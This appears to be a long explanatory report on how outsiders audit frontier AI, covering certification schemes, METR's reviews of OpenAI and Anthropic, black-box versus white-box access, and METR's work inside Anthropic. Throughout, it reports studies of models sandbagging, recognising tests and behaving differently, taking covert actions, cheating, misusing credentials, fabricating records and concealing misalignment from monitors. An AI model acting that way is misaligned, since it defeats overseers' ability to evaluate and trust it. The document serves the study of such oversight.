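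OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products its security audits cover, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the platform through which developers use OpenAI's models. The list names only products, so an outsider can't tell whether the auditors also examined the systems where OpenAI trains and stores unreleased models. This matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues point out that testing a model's behaviour does nothing to prevent such theft. A security audit might help prevent it if the audit covers the systems where the weights are stored.

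It also helps to check who made each assessment. OpenAI states that the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry has evaluated its business products at Level 1, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment".

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing files with little supervision. The scheme has more than 50 controls and covers threats that SOC 2 doesn't, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent itself and retests it every quarter.

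Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba has an interest in promoting the audits, but if its description is accurate, AIUC-1 tests the product far more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But the result applies only to a specific deployment. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify and with which tools. A company could certify a customer-service agent built on a frontier model, and its customers would learn little about what else that model can do.

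AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. An agent's seller chooses its auditor from those AIUC has accredited. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

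AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is an advantage over an ordinary certifier, which earns the same fee whether its judgement is right or wrong. The argument is most persuasive for common, insurable mistakes, such as an agent paying out refunds it shouldn't. For a rare disaster, the policy limit caps the insurer's loss, and years of low claims wouldn't show that the certificates were sound.

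### What companies write about their own models

Outsiders who want to learn what a frontier model can do usually start with the system card, a document the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. Some companies, including Anthropic, also publish risk reports, in which they present arguments and evidence about how much risk their models pose. The company decides what goes into both. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

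An expert can still learn a lot from such documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, describes how reviewers look for weak reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But it warns that documents show how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in operation. A reviewer with only the document can find a bad argument but will often miss a false statement of fact. Rerunning the company's tests can expose some of these errors, including mistakes in how the company ran the tests.

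System cards may also include outsiders' results. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 had a section on an evaluation in which METR combined its own tests with assurances from OpenAI.

### METR's review of GPT-5 and its successor

In 2025 METR examined whether GPT-5, or models developed from it soon afterwards, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. METR could test the model and read its reasoning, but test results and reasoning can both mislead if the developer has trained the model to hide its abilities. METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions, called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

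METR left some details out of the published GPT-5 report, including the exact wording of the checklist. Sato, a METR staff member, said that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions. In November 2025 METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. METR stated that it had not verified the answers and assumed they were true. The table shows OpenAI's answers beside METR's own work. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

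| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI answered | What METR examined itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, with no sign of deliberate underperformance |
| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving evaluators | Its abilities fitted the growth in computing power used for training | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 |
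| OpenAI had no evidence or tools that would change the result | It knew of no contrary evidence and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | Two alternative set-ups, including OpenAI's own, which seemed to perform worse than METR's |
| The model had no easy chance to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical work | No test reported |
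| METR's forecast for the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information | A projection from earlier models, with a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026 |

METR concluded that further development on the existing trend posed low risk of either outcome over the next six months. Its evidence included the model's failure in all ten attempts at two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours.

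A model that was underperforming on purpose would also have failed, so METR searched the model's reasoning for signs of this, with help from an automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. But the absence of such signs means much less if training has taught the model to keep those thoughts out of its written reasoning, and METR had only OpenAI's assurance that it had not. METR also argued that deception was unlikely because the model's abilities were on trend, but part of the evidence for that, including scores on other tests, also came from OpenAI.

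The answer about sabotage depended entirely on OpenAI, because testing the model cannot show how a company uses it internally. An evaluator who could talk to staff and inspect the systems might settle the question.

Unverified answers still have some value. They are more specific than a general promise to take safety seriously, so employees can recognise false answers and later investigators can check them. OpenAI also gave them quickly, answering the most critical questions within five days. METR warned the public not to treat the review as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

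By June 2026 OpenAI's assurances were harder to rely on. In its review of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted OpenAI's report of attempts to instruct another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that developers need to make sure training isn't simply teaching models to evade monitoring, and that outsiders can't check this without deep access to internal systems.

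### Is there a standard to certify against?

An SA8000 auditor can count the exits on a factory floor and compare the number with a rule. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing comparable exists for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks verifying companies' claims is worthwhile, but that talk of "auditing" is premature.

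Cotra thinks the claims companies make about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An audit couldn't disprove "Our monitoring is strong," for example. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "Our monitor catches 79% of artificial examples," but would still not know whether 79% is enough or whether real attempts look like the artificial ones. Companies do report results on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but Cotra objects that training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

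Cotra concludes that outside investigators should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which is useful because legal and social barriers make it hard to share them privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast development, could help decide what an adequate standard would be. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent full openness. For example, METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

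The Frontier Model Forum agrees that technical standards are missing, and says that this makes evaluators' results difficult to compare.

### What auditors can already check

Brundage and colleagues think auditing can begin now. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. They object to relying on publication alone because some information must stay secret and the details take expertise to interpret. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding if an assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, METR would have had to withdraw its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max if OpenAI had begun to rely on the model for critical safety work. The paper's many co-authors include two people from AIUC, which sells certification, and three from METR.

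Gomez and colleagues give practical reasons for starting with processes. They compare audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), and of governance (such as who can stop a release). They rate governance audits as the least costly and the longest valid, and note that auditors already have established methods for them. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities but need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they are plausible because a company changes its committees less often than its models.

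An auditor could therefore establish today whether a company ran the tests its own policy requires before a release, whether former employees can still access the weights, or whether the company's public reports omitted serious incidents recorded in its internal log. These questions have definite answers even though nobody can yet say how much monitoring is enough. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance currently covers governance or compliance with companies' safety policies.

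Cotra's objection applies to loss of control, while Brundage and colleagues also cover theft, misuse and ordinary errors, with which other industries have more experience. It makes sense to certify security and procedures now, and to leave the question of whether a model could escape human control to open investigation. But the public may take a certificate of security and procedures as evidence that a model can't escape control, much as buyers could misread the audit report at Rana Plaza.

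| Document | What it attests | Who checked | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's procedures for managing AI met the standard | An accredited private certifier | Whether a given model is dangerous, and whether the company's limits are strict enough |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Security and related controls for certain products, over a stated period | An independent auditor | How models behave, and the security of systems outside the scope |
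| AIUC-1 certificate | A specific AI agent met the scheme's controls | AIUC, and an auditor the seller chose | Other agents, and what the underlying model can do |
| System card | The company's account of a model's tests and safeguards | Mostly the company, sometimes with outside evaluators | What the company left out, and whether the tests were adequate |
| Risk report | The company's argument about how much risk its models pose | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer | Whether the evidence is complete and accurate |
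| OpenAI's checklist answers | Facts about training and internal use | Nobody outside OpenAI | Whether the answers are true |
| METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Low risk of two specific outcomes for six months, if the trend holds and the answers are true | METR | Misuse, alignment and sudden breakthroughs |

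## What can evaluators learn from testing a model without seeing inside it?

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it needed OpenAI's unverified answers to decide what the results meant. Any evaluator with black-box access has the same problem, because she sees only how a model responds to her inputs and has to infer the rest.

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task, provided it did not exploit a flaw in the scoring or recall the solution from its training data. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have worded the instructions badly, supplied the wrong tools or run out of time. The model may also have hidden what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that black-box tests can show a fault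 exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can rule out a fault without further assumptions.

Evaluators can use repeated tests to estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If they see no misbehaviour in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This limit applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests.

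*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access gives the auditor concrete evidence about the system itself, whatever its internal design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but later evidence has made that claim hard to defend.

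### Time, versions and reasoning text

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get much less. Evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

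It is not clear that evaluators have been given more time since. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

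Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they may find only obvious problems. But a longer evaluation requires the company to assign staff to it and perhaps delay the release. The company may also change the model in the meantime, in which case the evaluator will have tested a version that nobody will use.

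What evaluators can learn also depends on which version of the model they test. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that block certain inputs or outputs. An evaluator who gets only the finished product can learn what an ordinary user could get from it. But when it refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, she can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards stopped it from answering. To estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, she needs a version without them.

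Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read the full text may be able to tell a refusal from a genuine failure, or see that the model considered deceiving her. Asking the model afterwards why it did something is a poor substitute because, as Casper and colleagues note, such explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. The reasoning text can also be incomplete.

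### When the model recognises the test

A test may itself give an AI model enough information to recognise that it is being tested, even without warning. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make an unannounced test more like an announced one.

One way to measure how well models can tell evaluations from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answer up to five questions about whether each came from a test. Each model's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic,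 OpenAI and Google).

These scores depend on the method. Every model tested was more likely to classify a conversation as real if a Claude model had taken part in it, and questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. Li and colleagues adjusted for both problems, but their examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. They treat the results as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

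Models sometimes remark in their reasoning text, without being prompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the rate as significantly higher than in earlier models. The research group Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

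Ordinary training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about grading and oversight as it trained them to be more capable. If that is typical, developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their output. Anthropic looked for this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, gives the results for individual turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests.

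| Sign of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the clear cases. Internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test appeared in 29% of whole transcripts. Anthropic considered that share low enough, together with its other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

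By November 2026 Anthropic was using a stricter definition, which counts a transcript only if the model's awareness of being evaluated appears to have shaped a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counts as a link between that awareness and something the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Because the definition changed, the 43% can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview.

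In a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. A reader learns that awareness may have influenced many of the results, but not whether the model would behave better or worse without it.

### How awareness changes behaviour

Evaluators can edit a model's reasoning to measure how remarks about being in a test affect its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, removed such remarks from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 or inserted them, and counted covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports the results.

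Telling a model it is being tested is simpler and needs only black-box access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, on a task that tempts a model to cheat.

| Model and change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, remarks about testing removed | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3, remarks about testing inserted | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
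| Fable 5.1, told that the task was a benchmark | Cheating | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2, told that the task was a benchmark | Cheating | 34% | 7% |

In these experiments, awareness made the models look better. The Fable results come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They also complicate comparisons between versions, because an evaluator could report either of two figures as the improvement. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 when neither was told about the benchmark, and 46 points less often when both were.

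OpenAI found an effect in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations in real use. The test checked whether a model respected warnings it came across during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

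The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But what they thought the test was about seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

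Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them a purpose for the evaluation changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes had opposite effects. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison with real use, where the matching was only approximate. However, both findings come from one developer's study of six of its own models.

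So awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that every score is too favourable. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 had only modest effects on behaviour, and that the trend was worth watching.

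More realistic tests can help for a while. But according to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's experience, a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and even simulations built from real conversations can contain inconsistencies that reveal they are simulations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. The audits caught models using credentials that weren't theirs and fabricating records without telling the user. Evaluators can therefore find serious faults even in models that are able to recognise tests.

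### The case for looking inside

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box testing and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that month that auditors needed white-box access, including the ability to fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples. They said auditors also needed "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

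Some of the reasons for giving auditors more access are practical. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which is far more efficient than trying inputs blindly. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Company records help an auditor choose what to test and trace a problem to its source.

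Their argument about activations is more ambitious. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, she can only look for a pattern in the answers. If she can also see the activations, she can test whether a classifier can predict from them whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably doesn't have the information it would need to adapt its answers. This is stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, but a better classifier might still detect what the first one missed.

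In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for source code, which reveals little about what a model learned in training, but it doesn't extend to weights and activations.

In May 2026 Apollo Research updated the argument in an article written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It wants evaluators, at minimum, to be able to read a model's full reasoning text, test versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tune the model and examine its activations. Its main reason is that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could behave well for the evaluator and differently afterwards, a problem linked to evaluation awareness. Reading the model's reasoning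 would catch this only if the model wrote it down, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest that it often wouldn't.

It also recommends that outsiders get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show this is unnecessary. For example, Anthropic has suppressed internal signals of test awareness in some of its models to see how the models behave without them, and outsiders can repeat that test only if they can suppress those signals too.

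Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its claim that evaluators must assume that awareness always materially affects black-box results also goes beyond the evidence. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from simply telling models that they were being evaluated. A safer claim is that an evaluator with black-box access usually can't tell whether, or how much, awareness affected her results.

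### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, which they believe match three standards named in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the level below.

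| Access | What it adds | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Helps distinguish refusals and underperformance from real limits | AL1 |
| Versions without safety training or filters | Shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | AL1 |
| Probabilities the model assigns to possible words | More precise estimates from fewer runs | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Can bring out dormant abilities | AL2 |
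| Full access to activations | Possible signs of deception or unstated test awareness | AL3 |
| Detailed breakdown of training data | Clues to what the model has learned and where to look for faults | AL3 |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think companies could already provide AL2. They based the levels on public information and accept that others may read the code differently.

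By this standard, SecureBio's four days of access to Astra fell short even of AL1. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but an evaluator who can read the full reasoning and switch off the filters has much more access than a paying customer.

Apollo Research's minimum draws on all three levels, because it includes activations. In January, Charnock and colleagues placed full access to activations beyond the state of the art because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that the state of the art has to include it, because evaluators can no longer answer the question with older methods. Whoever officially interprets the code would have to decide whether "state of the art" means what companies already allow or what a reliable test requires.

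### How reliable are the deeper methods?

White-box methods can also be wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI to test these methods. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers verify their real ability. The other three performed honestly but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models had been trained to underperform.

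In the first phase, that team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

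The black-box methods did worst. One of the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that the team couldn't detect it from transcripts or prompts. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits of honest models, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

Fine-tuning worked much better for recovering a model's abilities than for deciding whether it had hidden them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagger. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a better score did not prove a model had been holding back. This ambiguity hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know whether the model, or the company that trained it, was hiding something.

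The experiment can't supply general error rates because Taylor and colleagues had only one team of detectives and ten models, including those from a practice round, and the tests had clear right answers. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist fine-tuning more than one with a password, but it might also be easier to catch if it reasons about its strategy in writing.

Suppressing test awareness also has uncertain results. When Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator, with limited effects on other tests, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary that quotes the system card. The model may be less safe in real use than its scores suggest. But it may also recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case Anthropic had disabled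 part of a working safeguard. Suppression also reduced written mentions of tests more than unwritten signs of test awareness, so a transcript that doesn't mention testing doesn't show that the intervention worked.

Evaluators disagree on how much they can conclude from current tests. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a test's results apply outside its specific settings. He also sees fairly strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks to serve long-term goals. These doubts are compatible with that conclusion because it concerns only one kind of motive, and a model can cheat on a task without having any plan beyond it.

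A clean result from a probe is weak evidence until the evaluator has tried it on models known to be deceptive and on honest ones with odd habits. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and what methods they used. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a finding of no sandbagging came after a week of prompting or after a serious attempt to restore any hidden ability through training.

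## What changed when an evaluator moved from reading reports to working inside Anthropic?

Tests of a released model can't show how fast a company is improving the models it hasn't released, or how much of its research those models now do. METR has studied such questions at Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed one of the company's reports using private documents and staff interviews. By a year later, it had spent eleven weeks at the company working with internal data.

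### A report on sabotage

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial risk report on sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding weaknesses in code. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

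For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4. It also answered a checklist of assurances much like the one METR sent OpenAI. METR then asked staff further questions in writing and on calls, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

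Anthropic revised the report in response. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not have made obvious. This slightly lowered its confidence, but METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

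Anthropic removed some technical details from the public report, including how it trains models and filters their training data. It asked METR to comment publicly on these redactions, and METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. Of the removed details, only those about how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it mattered to METR's own assessment. METR could not publish the checklist answers, so readers had to trust its reading of them.

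### A miscounted survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May 2026, again with some non-public material, and found that the evidence did not support it.

Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, an error that people who read only the summary would probably not have noticed. More broadly, METR criticized the argument for leaving out a possibility short of full automation, in which AI greatly accelerates AI research while people still run it.

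METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The lack of such reports is some evidence when outsiders have been using a model for months, but almost none when a model is used only inside the company.

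Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any particular redactions this time. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Publishing the original kept the fault on the record, which a certificate issued after a correction might not do.

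METR did two narrower pieces of work. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days through Anthropic's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. In October, it reviewed a risk report using only the document. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR did both while working inside the company on a different question, so its access did not simply grow from one project to the next.

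### Eleven weeks with internal data

That question was how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is nearly 140 working days, somewhat more than the rare 100-day factory investigation described to Human Rights Watch. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

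Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test. The employee-level access that Anthropic announced on 15 October is a separate arrangement.

METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a marked acceleration. According to the assessment, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to speed up progress overall. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies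 only to well-specified tasks, and the team did not fully agree on it. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### What grew 1.9 times as fast

The main measurement behind this judgement uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

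acceleration = AECI points gained per year since October 2025 / AECI points gained per year before.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. For example, using invented figures, scores that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

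The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects only how precisely each model's score is known, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

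METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Inside access changed the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The newer models' scores made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. From the released models alone, someone could have argued that progress had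 jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

METR could also date an unreleased model by the day most employees got access to it, and so place it on the same timeline as publicly known models. Outsiders who date progress by product launches can miss a model that is already being used to help build the next one.

### Faster work and faster progress

Rising benchmark scores are a result of research and don't directly measure how much faster researchers work. The researchers' own estimates of that speedup were much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

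Even if the polls were accurate, models might be improving only twice as fast. Suppose (the figures are invented) that AI makes 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. Developing a model would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Some of these extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

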